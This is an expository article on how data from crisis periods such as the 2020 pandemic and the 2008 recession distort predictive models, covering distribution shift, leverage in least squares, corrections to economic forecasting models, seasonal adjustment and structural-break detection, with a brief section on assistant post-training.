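# How Training Data from Crisis Periods Entrenches Temporary Conditions in AI Behavior

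## Training windows, temporary conditions and what a model learns from them

Researchers in Munich trained two versions of a neural network to predict which patients would die around the time of an operation, adding records from the first wave of COVID-19 to the second version's training data. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) reports that the second version did worse than the first on patients who arrived after that wave had passed.

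Newer data usually help a predictive model, but data from an abnormal period contain regularities that end when the period does, and the model learns those too. Systems that grade loan applicants, forecast sales, warn of sepsis or answer questions in plain language all depend on records from a particular period. If that period includes a pandemic, a recession or a boom sustained by emergency aid, the model can go on acting as if those conditions had never ended.

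A model's training window is the period its training data come from. A crisis window is a part of the training window when conditions were unusually bad or unusually good. A temporary condition is one that held during the crisis window and later ended, such as a halt to planned surgery or a pause in loan repayments. Entrenchment occurs when a model keeps acting as if a temporary condition still holds after it has ended.

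### Fitting a model to past examples

To fit a model is to choose its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that its predictions miss the recorded outcomes by as little as possible on average. Take a lender with n past loans. For loan number i the file holds some inputs xᵢ (income, credit score, payment history) and an outcome yᵢ (repaid or defaulted). A loss function l measures how far the model's prediction f(xᵢ) fell from the outcome, and training searches for the f that makes this average smallest:

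(1/n) × Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls a model's average loss on its training data the empirical risk. It is an estimate of the average loss over the whole population, which nobody can measure directly.

The formula has no term for the date, so a default from April 2020 counts exactly as much as one from 2015, and shuffling the loans doesn't change the average. This reflects the assumption that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one unchanging source. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption when it sets out maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a probability model. There, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its examples, which is also the same in any order. In ordinary batch training,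 the developer also expects the cases the model will encounter in use to come from that same source.

Training doesn't have to treat all periods equally. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, multiply the average loss of each past period by its own weight. Weighting each of K past periods by 1/K is the same as ordinary pooling if the periods hold equally many examples. Giving the latest period a weight of 1 and the rest 0 trains the model only on the newest data. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a data point's weight with each step of age, is a compromise between the two. None of these rules depends on whether a period was abnormal, so discounting just after a crisis gives the crisis the most weight. Jeong and colleagues intend their method for the small random changes that remain once an analyst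 has accounted for trends, seasons and identifiable breaks, so the analyst has to account for the crisis before using it.

A model most readily learns the base rate in its training window, meaning how often an outcome occurs in the whole population considered. If 6 percent of the loans in the window defaulted, a well-fitted model's predictions will average about 6 percent. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 6 in 100 of the loans it gives a 6 percent risk do default. Checking this requires a large set of loans, and those loans come from a particular period. A model can therefore have excellent calibration during a crisis and poor calibration a year later, even if its parameters haven't changed.

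### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students have learned, classifies these shifts by which part of the data changes. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs.

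In a covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given case, P(y|x), stays the same. When hospitals postponed planned operations in the spring of 2020, the patients who still had surgery were on average older and sicker than before, and a model trained on few such patients had little data for predicting their outcomes. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, tested 269 models built on surgical records from 2014 to 2019. The death rate stayed near 1 percent in the first wave of COVID-19, but the mix of inputs changed and the models became less accurate.

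In a label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but the cases with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cough appears in 80 percent of people who have a disease and 10 percent of people who do not. During an outbreak, 20 percent of patients have the disease, so the chance that a coughing patient has it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67 percent. Later, only 2 percent have it, and the chance drops to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14 percent, even though the cough is still as common in each group. A model fitted during the outbreak still gives 67 percent.

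*Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* tested a tool that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, using 2,892 later admissions at the same six hospitals. The tool still ranked patients by risk nearly as well as before, but its positive predictions were correct less often, probably because deaths and ventilator use had fallen. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking, may be enough to fix this kind of problem.

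In a concept shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same, but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which a radiologist might have attributed to bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and to COVID-19 afterwards. This is perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, since P(y|x) is what a predictive model estimates. It can also be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. The pictures stay the same, so inspecting them would not reveal the change.

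Real crises mix the three kinds of shift. Kagerbauer and colleagues, for example, attribute the failures they measured to both covariate shift and concept shift. Identifying the kind of shift also doesn't show how long it will last. Econometricians call it a structural break when the relationship that generates the data changes at some date. A break may be permanent or may reverse within months, and the two can look the same on the day it happens.

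### Failing when the crisis begins and failing when it ends

People who write about models and the pandemic often run together two failures that have opposite causes.

One problem arises when a model trained before a crisis is used during it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used program that flags possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9 percent of patients triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after, 21 percent did, and the daily number of alerts had risen by 43 percent even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients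 were sicker. Retailers had a simpler version of the problem. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined*, one manager said the company's automated demand forecasts "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well."

The other failure, which is the subject here, comes later, when a model is trained on the sales history. Any such model will treat those eight weeks of zeros as evidence about demand. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a small seasonal case in which a recommendation system performs well all winter and keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas.

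Both failures appear in a study of 538,942 American mortgages by Kündig and Sigrist (2024), *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*. They retrained several models every year on all the data up to that point and used each to predict the following year's defaults. In 2020 every model, trained on data that ended before the crisis, became markedly worse at telling which borrowers would default. The one-year spike in defaults then entered the training data, and every model predicted very high worst-case losses for 2021. By then the models' ranking of borrowers had begun to recover, but the level of predicted losses was too high. The overshoot was largest in the two models that let local risk vary over time, and smaller in those that held local risk constant. So a model that takes account of dates can still entrench a crisis if it carries the previous year's abnormal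 risk forward.

Retraining is the obvious fix for a model that a crisis has made less accurate, but it also carries the conditions of the crisis into the next model. Before a crisis, developers can do little with the data they have to prepare for it. Kagerbauer and colleagues tried giving recent records more weight and using only the last six months of data. Unsurprisingly, since none of those records came from a pandemic, neither method prevented the loss of accuracy in the first wave. Afterwards, the relevant data exist, but it is hard to know how much of what they show is still true.

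### From the record to the next model

Entrenchment can run through five steps: recording, fitting, deciding, gathering new data and retraining. Lending shows them well.

Datasets can record the same crisis differently, so what a model learns depends on which one it is trained on. In 2020 a US relief law, the CARES Act, gave many borrowers forbearance, a permitted pause in payments. The Federal Reserve (2021) judged that this and other temporary provisions had probably made a borrower's recent payment history a less reliable signal of credit risk. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes the same difficulty in mortgage data: unemployment jumped to 14.8 percent and fell within months, while forbearance changed how distress was recorded. Measures of distress from the period can therefore disagree. Kündig and Sigrist counted a loan as defaulted once it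 was 90 days behind, and their data show a spike in 2020. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described consumer delinquency in the pandemic as low and declining. They can both be right, because the relief programs kept skipped payments from damaging credit reports.

Fitting the model turns these entries into parameters, and the reason behind an entry is lost unless someone recorded it as an input. A decision rule then turns the model's output into an approval or a refusal. People can build a temporary condition into this step by hand. *Data Science, Quarantined* reports that JPMorgan Chase raised its minimum credit score for new mortgages to 700. It also quotes an executive at another company who kept the old credit model but added "an extra risk factor," which someone will have to remember to remove when conditions change.

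A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If the lender turned away a whole class of applicants because of a crisis and later retrains its model on the loans it did make, the new training window may contain nothing to show that those applicants have become good risks again. The model could then keep rejecting them after the crisis ends. Economists use the term hysteresis for this kind of effect, which persists after its cause has gone.

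Unusually good conditions can also mislead a model. The pandemic made many American borrowers look safer than they had before. According to *The Role of Credit Scores*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, forbearance, government subsidies and limited spending during lockdowns probably kept default rates unusually low, and credit scores rose considerably in 2020 and 2021. Credit card delinquencies began to climb at the end of 2021. A model trained on the good months would lend too freely once the aid stopped, and the lender would see those mistakes as defaults. A model trained on a slump would be too cautious, which is harder to discover because of selective labels, since the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused.

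### How an AI assistant is trained

An AI assistant learns first from text and then from people's judgments. In pretraining, the developer trains a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts that model. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as pretrained on large, diverse datasets and then given substantial post-training towards the values in a written constitution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lays out the classic recipe for post-training. The developer fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of good answers, then shows people pairs of outputs and records which one they prefer. The developer uses these preference data to fit a reward model, which scores outputs as people would. This step commonly relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the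 difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behavior. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) surveys variants of this recipe. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, and constitutional AI replaces some of the human comparisons with the model's own critiques of its answers against written principles.

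An assistant therefore has more than one training window. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were trained on public internet material as of March 2025, along with data from labeling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. The text may go back decades, but the ratings come from the weeks or months when the raters worked, which can fall within a crisis even if most of the text was written outside one.

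Standard reward modeling fits a model in much the same way as in the loan example. The input is a request with two candidate answers, the outcome is the answer the rater chose, and every comparison counts equally whatever its date. Suppose that raters in a frightening month favor the more cautious of two answers about health or money, but the same people would choose the other a year later. This is a concept shift because the preferred answer changes while the inputs stay the same, so no one can detect it by looking at the inputs.

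## How a few abnormal months change a fitted model

Some training examples move the fitted parameters much more than others, even though each is counted once. In least squares, the method behind most economic forecasting models, a few months of extreme values can outweigh decades of ordinary ones.

### Leverage

Least squares picks the parameters that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. In the simplest case there is one input x, one outcome y and one slope b, and the prediction is b times x. The slope with the smallest squared error is

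b = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

This is a weighted average of the individual rows' slopes, yᵢ/xᵢ, with weights proportional to xᵢ². A row with an x of 20 has 400 times the weight of a row with an x of 1. Statisticians call a row's share of the total weight its leverage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster has ten years of monthly data, or 120 rows. In 114 ordinary months x² averages 1 and the slope is 0.9. In six crisis months x is either 20 or −20 and the slope is 0.3. The ordinary months add 114 to the bottom of the formula and 0.9 × 114 = 102.6 to the top. The crisis months add 6 × 400 = 2,400 to the bottom and 0.3 × 2,400 = 720 to the top. The fitted slope is

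b = (102.6 + 720) / (114 + 2,400) = 0.33

The crisis months make up 5 percent of the rows but have about 95 percent of the weight. Adding just one of them to the 114 ordinary months would lower the slope to 0.43.

Suppose x is how far unemployment was from its normal level last month, and y is how far it is from that level this month. The slope is then the persistence of unemployment, the fraction of any deviation that remains a month later. After six months, 53 percent of a deviation is left if the slope is 0.9, but only about 0.1 percent is left if the slope is 0.33. A forecaster who kept using the slope of 0.33 after the crisis would expect any ordinary slump to end almost immediately, although 114 of the 120 months in the file indicate the opposite.

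High-leverage months distort the fitted slope when they also follow a different relationship from the ordinary months, or when their random errors are so large that six months are too few to average them out. If the crisis months had followed the ordinary slope of 0.9, the fitted slope would have stayed at 0.9, and the forecaster could have been more confident in it, because widely spread values of x make the estimate of the slope more precise.

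One remedy is to divide both x and y by 20 in the crisis rows. This leaves each row's slope, y/x, unchanged but reduces its x² from 400 to 1. The fitted slope becomes (102.6 + 1.8) / (114 + 6) = 0.87. The crisis months now have 5 percent of the weight, the same as their share of the rows. Deleting those rows would give 0.9.

### Three months of 2020 in a forecasting model

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, applied this kind of rescaling to American economic data. A VAR, or vector autoregression, is a set of linear equations that forecasts several series at once, predicting each of them from the recent past of all of them. Unemployment this month might depend on unemployment, employment and prices last month, the month before, and so on. Because past outcomes serve as inputs, an extreme month enters the fitting first as an outcome and then again as an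 input for later months. The model here looked back 13 months. It covered unemployment, employment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020, and its equation was

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

Here yₜ is the list of this month's values, C is a list of constants, the B's are tables of coefficients, and p is the number of past months the model uses. The last term is the month's surprise, the part that past values don't predict. It is a random shock of ordinary size, εₜ, multiplied by a scaling factor, sₜ. The factor is 1 in every month before March 2020. The procedure estimates a separate factor from the data for each of March, April and May 2020, and after May the factor falls toward 1 at a steady rate. Dividing the whole equation by sₜ turns it into an ordinary regression on rescaled rows, as dividing by 20 did in the example.

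The most likely factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. In April alone, unemployment rose by 10 percentage points. Because least squares uses squared errors, a factor of 70 divides the weight of the April row by 4,900.

Lenza and Primiceri also set all three factors to 1, which treats the pandemic months like any others. The results were explosive, meaning that the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grew over time when they should have died away. They thought these results too unreasonable to print. The crisis months made persistence too low in the invented example and too high here, so nobody can assume in advance which way a crisis will shift a model's estimates.

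Dropping the three months is the same as making their factors infinite. It gave nearly the same responses as the rescaled model, and Lenza and Primiceri accept it for estimating the coefficients but object to it for forecasting. A forecast should include a range, whose width depends on how large surprises usually are. A model fitted only on data up to February 2020 bases that range on the surprises of the previous three decades, but the surprises during this episode were dozens of times larger. As a result, the ranges for its short-term consumption forecasts were much too narrow.

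Lenza and Primiceri's own ranges, however, depended on a guess that surprises would shrink back to normal at about 20 percent a month, because data ending in May 2020 could not show the actual rate. In the working paper, they warned that dropping the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty." The journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), softened this to "may underestimate."

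### Six months out of 47 years

In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia (2022) fitted a vector autoregression (VAR), a type of forecasting model, to eight series of American data from January 1975 to March 2022. The six months from March to August 2020 made up about 1 percent of the sample. Treating these months as ordinary lowered the estimated persistence of employment and unemployment. It also changed the estimated persistence of consumption so much that the estimates with and without a correction for the pandemic hardly overlapped. The direction of the consumption change is uncertain, because the 2022 version of the paper reports a lower uncorrected estimate, while a revision using data through December 2022 (Cascaldi-Garcia, 2023) reports a higher one. The coefficients for stock prices and the general price level, which had moved less sharply in 2020, barely changed.

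The correction also changed the forecasts. Given the same data in March 2022, the uncorrected model predicted that unemployment would start rising almost immediately, while the corrected model predicted about eight months of falling unemployment before any rise. A central bank's view of the year ahead would have been very different depending on which forecast it read.

The pandemic data also changed the model's estimates for events unrelated to the virus. Cascaldi-Garcia estimated how employment responds when investors suddenly demand a higher premium for holding risky corporate bonds. Employment fell by about 0.15 percent within two months in the uncorrected model, but took about nine months to fall that far in the corrected one. Employment had collapsed within weeks in 2020, and the uncorrected model had incorporated some of that speed as if it were a general feature of the economy.

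Cascaldi-Garcia's correction uses month dummies, which are extra inputs that each equal 1 in one month and 0 in all others. A dummy's coefficient can take whatever value makes the equation fit that month, so the ordinary coefficients no longer have to account for it. In the slope example, giving each of the six crisis rows its own dummy would let the model fit all six exactly, and the other 114 rows would bring the slope back to 0.9. Each series in the VAR has its own coefficient on each dummy, so the correction can be large for employment in April 2020 and close to nothing for stock prices, whereas Lenza and Primiceri's factor scales every series by the same amount in a given month.

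An unrestricted dummy discards all the information the month could add about the other coefficients. The 2023 revision adds a setting that limits how far the dummies can move, ranging from absorbing the crisis months entirely to having no effect. Cascaldi-Garcia chose the value under which the model as a whole gave the observed data the highest probability, and this discounted the pandemic months heavily but not completely.

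The revision also tests which months need this treatment. For each six-month window in the sample, it compares a model that treats the window as ordinary with one that uses dummy variables to absorb it. The ordinary model did better for every window until those starting between November 2019 and April 2020, which are exactly the windows that contain April 2020. Its advantage also shrank around the recessions of 1980 and 2008, but not enough to call for a correction.

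Real data can't show whether a corrected coefficient is the true one, so Cascaldi-Garcia also ran a simulation with known coefficients. It used four artificial series of 600 periods, and at period 501 all of them received shocks of between 5 and 20 times the normal size. For the series with the largest and longest-lasting shock, the true coefficient fell outside the uncorrected model's range of estimates but inside the corrected model's range. For the series with the smallest shock, it fell inside both. Dummies that absorbed everything overcorrected, leaving the true coefficient of the worst-hit series almost outside the range. Because the simulation was built so that the relationships never changed, it is good evidence that the method works if the economy returns to its old relationships after a crisis, but not that a real economy does return to them.

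### Leaving the months out

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tried the simplest correction. They took an eleven-series VAR they had built years earlier, fitted it on data up to January 2020, and published its forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. They compared them with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists.

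In May 2020, a version of the model fitted to data that included the latest months gave a median forecast that GDP, or total economic output, would end the year more than 40 percent below its December 2019 level. The version fitted only through January forecast a drop of about 20 percent. Both forecasts were far too low, and those of the surveyed economists were much more accurate. From July 2020, though, the version fitted without the crisis months was about as accurate as the survey.

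Leaving a month out of the fitting had not been enough in May because the forecast still used that month's data. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a one-series model. If persistence is π and the latest value is yₜ, the forecast h months ahead is πʰyₜ. With a persistence of 0.9 and a latest value 20 units above normal, the forecast for six months later is still 10.6 units above normal, even though the persistence estimate is exactly right. This error goes away once the forecast starts from newer, calmer data. A distorted coefficient lasts as long as the crisis months stay in the training window at full weight, so it is the more serious cause of entrenchment.

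Carriero and colleagues also point out that a model can entrench the volatility of a crisis as well as its level. Many forecasting models let the typical size of surprises drift over time and usually treat any change in that size as permanent, so after a few volatile months they keep predicting volatile months. Carriero and colleagues add a component for brief spikes. Their model estimates from the data which months were spikes, so nobody has to list the crisis months by hand. It also found outliers in the decades before the pandemic.

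Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping everything after that, and they still call this approach promising in the journal version (Schorfheide and Song, 2024). Excluding those months is close to using Cascaldi-Garcia's dummies at their extreme setting. When the 2023 revision compared exclusion, rescaling and dummies on the bond-market question, the three methods gave very similar answers, all far from the uncorrected model's. The similarity suggests that most of the distortion came from March and April 2020, which all three methods discount. A February 2024 revision, listed on Cascaldi-Garcia's page for *Pandemic Priors*, reports more accurate forecasts than the alternatives.

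The main dispute is about how wide the forecast ranges should be. Lenza and Primiceri think that excluding the months makes the ranges too narrow. When Schorfheide and Song tried the rescaling method in their own model in 2021, it made the ranges for GDP unreasonably wide, because the estimated scaling factor took too long to return to 1. But their narrower ranges missed some outcomes, such as the fall in unemployment in late 2020, which was faster than the 90 percent range from July allowed. Some misses are normal for a 90 percent range, and seventeen monthly forecasts are too few to settle the dispute.

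Schorfheide and Song also found that by January 2021, including the pandemic months mainly widened their forecast ranges and no longer changed the medians much, which counts against the more alarming findings. But Cascaldi-Garcia's model still gave a different unemployment forecast more than a year later. The distortion that remains after a crisis seems to depend a good deal on which series the model contains and how its builder set it up.

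### Echoes in seasonal adjustment

The same problem affected official employment statistics after the 2008 financial crisis. Employment rises and falls with the calendar, as shops hire for Christmas and let people go in January. Statistical agencies estimate this regular pattern and remove it, a process called seasonal adjustment, so that readers can compare one month with the next. *Unseasonal Seasonals?* (Wright, 2013) reports that the adjustment shifted the monthly change in American payroll employment by an average of 660,000 jobs.

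Patterns change over the years, so the standard procedure estimates what is normal for a given January by taking a weighted average of that January and those in nearby years. One common version gives a weight of 1/3 to the year itself, 2/9 to each adjacent year, and 1/9 to each year two away. An abnormal January therefore strongly affects the estimate of what is normal. The latest year has even more influence because there may be few or no later years to average it with.

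The worst job losses of the recession came between November 2008 and March 2009. A financial collapse caused them, but the seasonal adjustment procedure attributed part of them to winter. The next winter, it overestimated the seasonal drop and added back too many jobs, so the adjusted figures looked too strong that winter and too weak over the rest of the year.

To measure the effect, Wright reproduced the procedure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the payroll figures, uses for 152 separate industry series. Wright then ran it again on invented data in which the same recession took place at a steady pace of about 550,000 lost jobs a month. The distortion is the difference between the two results. The published level of employment was too low by slightly more than 100,000 jobs in the second half of 2009 and too high by a similar number in the first half of 2010. The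 error recurred each year but weakened, and was small by 2013. *Seasonal Adjustment of CPS Labor Force Series During the Great Recession*, by Evans and Tiller, had instead proposed treating 2008 and 2009 as missing. When Wright applied this approach to the payroll data, it also produced a distortion of about 100,000 jobs in 2010.

Two other economists, Jurgen Kropf and Nicole Hudson, had found no material distortion. They corrected for the recession with gradual declines that ran, on average, from October 2007 to May 2010. Wright replies that such long declines leave in the data the sudden winter losses that cause the distortion. Wright's argument is stronger, since a correction spread over two and a half years does little to remove losses concentrated in five months.

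A distortion of 100,000 jobs is small compared with the job losses in a recession. Growth looked strong each spring from 2010 to 2012 and faded each summer, and Wright attributes only part of that pattern to faulty seasonal adjustment. At the start of each of those years, the Federal Reserve moved toward withdrawing its emergency support for the economy, then changed course when the recovery seemed to falter. Wright suggests that misleading seasonal estimates may have contributed to these shifts.

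The distortion faded because the procedure relies mostly on recent data. For 118 of the 152 series, it put 87 percent of the weight on five years of data. This lets one bad winter distort the results more, but the effect fades within two or three years. Spreading the weight over more years would have reduced the distortion, and Wright favors doing so for most series. The procedure would then be slower to pick up real changes, such as the growing surge in courier jobs each December as people moved their Christmas shopping online. Anyone choosing how much old data to keep faces the same trade-off.

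The Federal Reserve corrected its industrial production figures in June 2010 by adjusting much of the 2009 data before estimating the seasonal pattern. The BLS did not correct the payroll figures this way. Wright thinks the distortion was clear but understands the decision, because payroll figures influence elections and an agency that adjusts them by hand risks being accused of political bias.

In 2020 the BLS did intervene. Liberty Street Economics' *Reasonable Seasonals?* (2021), by David Lucca of the New York Fed and Wright, reports that the agency marked individual months as outliers, industry by industry, so that the procedure would ignore them. In April 2020 the affected industries accounted for about 90 percent of all employment. Lucca and Wright calculated that the remaining distortion would overstate job growth by roughly 90,000 jobs a month in March and April 2021, much less than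 if the agency had done nothing. Marking every industry as an outlier until the economy settled down would have removed the distortion completely, but the agency would then have been slower to detect any seasonal patterns that the pandemic had permanently changed.

### Classifiers and neural networks

All of these measurements come from linear models of quantities that can be 70 times more volatile than usual. Many AI systems are classifiers, which predict whether something will happen, and a yes-or-no outcome can't take extreme values.

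In logistic regression, a standard classifier, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and p is the predicted probability. During training, an example's effect on each coefficient is proportional to (p − y) times the matching input. Since p − y is always between −1 and 1, a bad prediction can increase that effect only up to a limit. Examples the model gets badly wrong still have more effect than those it gets right, so abnormal cases can have influence out of proportion to their number. If the inputs stay within a normal range, the number of crisis examples matters most.

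Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 percent of loans default in ordinary times and 12 percent in a crisis. If 5 percent of the training loans come from the crisis, the average predicted risk will be 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 12 = 2.5 percent, a modest error. If 30 percent come from the crisis, it will be 5 percent, two and a half times the ordinary rate. A lender that made most of its loans during an unusual period is therefore in more danger of misjudging ordinary risk than one with a long history, however severe the period was.

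A flexible model such as a neural network can fit different kinds of cases almost separately, so what matters is theSHARE of crisis records within each kind, which can be hard to see. A hospital might have 10,000 records, of which only 500 come from a crisis. But if 80 of its 100 patients with a rare condition were treated during the crisis, the model's predictions for that condition will mostly reflect the crisis. Checking only the share of crisis records in the whole dataset would not reveal this. The same flexibility can help if some input, such as the local infection rate, separates the crisis cases from the rest. The network can then learn a separate pattern for them with little effect on its other predictions, much as month dummies do in a VAR.

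An extreme input can still strongly affect a logistic regression or a neural network unless the developer caps or rescales it. Decision trees, which split cases at thresholds, are less sensitive because only the order of the values affects the split. A neural network that predicts a quantity, such as next week's sales, and trains on squared error behaves much like least squares, in that an example's influence grows with the size of its error. Developers can limit this influence by using a loss that grows more slowly or by capping the size of each training step.

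Reward models built on the Bradley–Terry formula are more like the loan classifier. A comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater felt, so its pull on the difference between the two scores is also limited. A month of ratings from frightened people would have little effect on a reward model if it supplied 1 percent of the comparisons on every subject, but much more if the developer had collected most of its health comparisons that month.

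## Telling a passing episode from a lasting break

Economists who rescaled or dropped data from the spring of 2020 assumed that those months were an exception. If the economy had changed for good that March, they would have been discounting the only data that still applied. Anyone who trains a model on data from a crisis faces the same choice, usually before it is clear whether the change will last. Statistical tests can detect fairly reliably that a relationship has changed, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will stay that way.

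### Tests that look back

Gregory Chow published the oldest of the standard tests in 1960. The analyst supplies the data, a regression model and the date of the suspected break, then fits the model twice: once with the same coefficients throughout, and once with separate coefficients before and after the date. Separate coefficients always fit at least as well, so what matters is whether the improvement is bigger than chance would produce. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting, measures it with an F statistic:

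F = [(SSE − SSE(T₁)) / k] / [SSE(T₁) / (n − m)]

SSE is the sum of squared errors with one set of coefficients, and SSE(T₁) is the sum when the coefficients change at date T₁. k is the number of coefficients that may change, n is the number of observations, and m is the total number of coefficients in the split model.

Suppose a model with an intercept and one slope is fitted to 120 months of data, so k is 2 and m is 4. If splitting the data reduces the sum of squared errors from 132 to 116, F is (16/2) / (116/116), or 8. With no break, F would exceed about 3.1 only 5 percent of the time, so a value of 8 is strong evidence of a change.

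Chow's test can detect a break soon after it happens, but with only a few later observations it relies on the errors having a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor assumption in a crisis. The analyst also has to choose the break date without looking at the data, because someone who picks the month where the series looks strangest will find "breaks" in pure noise.

Donald Andrews dealt with the second problem in 1993. The analyst calculates the statistic for every candidate date, takes the largest, and compares it with a stricter threshold that allows for the search. For the Wald statistic, a close relative of F, the 1 percent threshold rises from 6.63 to 12.16 when one coefficient may change. The test indicates whether there was a break and gives its most likely date.

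Even the stricter threshold can be too lenient in small samples. When Hansen tested a model of American GDP growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, the largest test statistic was 27, just over the 1 percent threshold of 26.72. But in simulations based on the same data but with no break in the coefficients, a value at least that high appeared about 11 percent of the time.

The test is also slow to detect a break. Estimates from a handful of observations are unreliable, so the test usually excludes break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample. That rules out the last 18 months of a ten-year sample and the last six years of a forty-year one, so a longer history means a longer wait. Andrews later designed a separate test for the end of the sample, which compares the model's recent errors with its errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. It can work with a few observations,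 but it can only show that the recent stretch is unusual.

Dating a break is harder than detecting one. Hansen found clear evidence that American growth became much steadier in the second half of 1983, when the variance of the model's errors fell by about two thirds. One standard method gave a 90 percent confidence interval for the date that covered three quarters of 1983, but another gave an interval from late 1980 to late 1993.

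### Two breaks that cancel out

A passing episode is hard for a single-break test to find because it contains two breaks, one at the start and one at the end. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, single out the case where the periods before and after the episode are alike.

Suppose a series averages 0 for 50 months, 1 for the next 20, and 0 again for the last 50. The best single split falls at one edge of the episode. This pools the 20 abnormal months with 50 normal ones, so the averages on the two sides are 0 and 20/70, or about 0.29. Two breaks recover the full difference of 1 and explain seven times as much of the variation.

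Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks in a series. The analyst supplies the data, a model, a maximum number of breaks and a minimum length for each segment. The method returns the number of breaks, their dates and a set of coefficients for each segment. For any given number of breaks, it chooses the dates that minimize the total squared error. A series of 120 months has only 7,260 possible segments, so a computer can evaluate each one once and then search for the best combination.

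One way to choose the number of breaks is to start with none and add one at a time until the next brings no significant improvement. Casini and Perron warn that this often stops too early. With a passing episode, for example, the first break may seem to add nothing until the second is included. They recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of any number up to a maximum, and suggest that a maximum of five is enough for most purposes.

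If every segment must span at least ten months, a short crisis such as the collapse of March to May 2020 can't be a segment of its own. The method also needs data from after an episode to identify its end, and by then a developer may already have retrained the model on the crisis.

### Detectors that run continuously

An organization with a model in use usually wants an alarm as the data arrive. A common choice is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Its input is the model's latest forecast error, divided by the usual size of such errors to give zₜ. The detector adds up errors that are larger than an allowance, here 0.5, and never lets the total fall below zero:

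Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold such as 5. If the true level rises by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 a month and the alarm comes after about ten months. If the level rises by three standard deviations, the alarm comes after two or three months. With no change, a false alarm occurs about once in 75 years of monthly data. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. To detect falls as well, the analyst runs a second sum on the errors with their signs reversed.

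The end of a crisis takes as long to detect as its beginning. If the organization adjusts the model to the new level after the first alarm, a return to the old level is another shift of the same size and takes another ten months to detect.

Brown, Durbin and Evans published a version of CUSUM for regression models in 1975, which analysts often apply to a completed dataset. Casini and Perron advise against relying on such tests because they can become less likely to detect a break as it gets larger. A big break inflates the estimate of ordinary noise, which makes the errors look small by comparison. A running detector avoids much of this problem if its noise estimate comes from an earlier, calm period.

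Bayesian online change-point detection produces probabilities rather than an alarm like CUSUM's. The analyst supplies the data, a model of what observations look like within one regime, and the chance that a new regime begins in any given month. The method then estimates how likely it is that the current regime has lasted each possible length of time. After each observation, it raises the probability of the lengths that made the observation more likely and lowers the rest.

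Suppose a series has averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst assumes a 1 percent chance of change each month. The average in a new regime could be almost anything, so the analyst gives it a wide range, with a standard deviation of about 5. The next observation is 3. This is about 15 times as likely under a new regime as under the old one, but change is rare, so the probability of a change is only 13 percent. If the following observation is also 3, the probability rises to 91 percent, so two months are enough to be fairly confident that something has changed.

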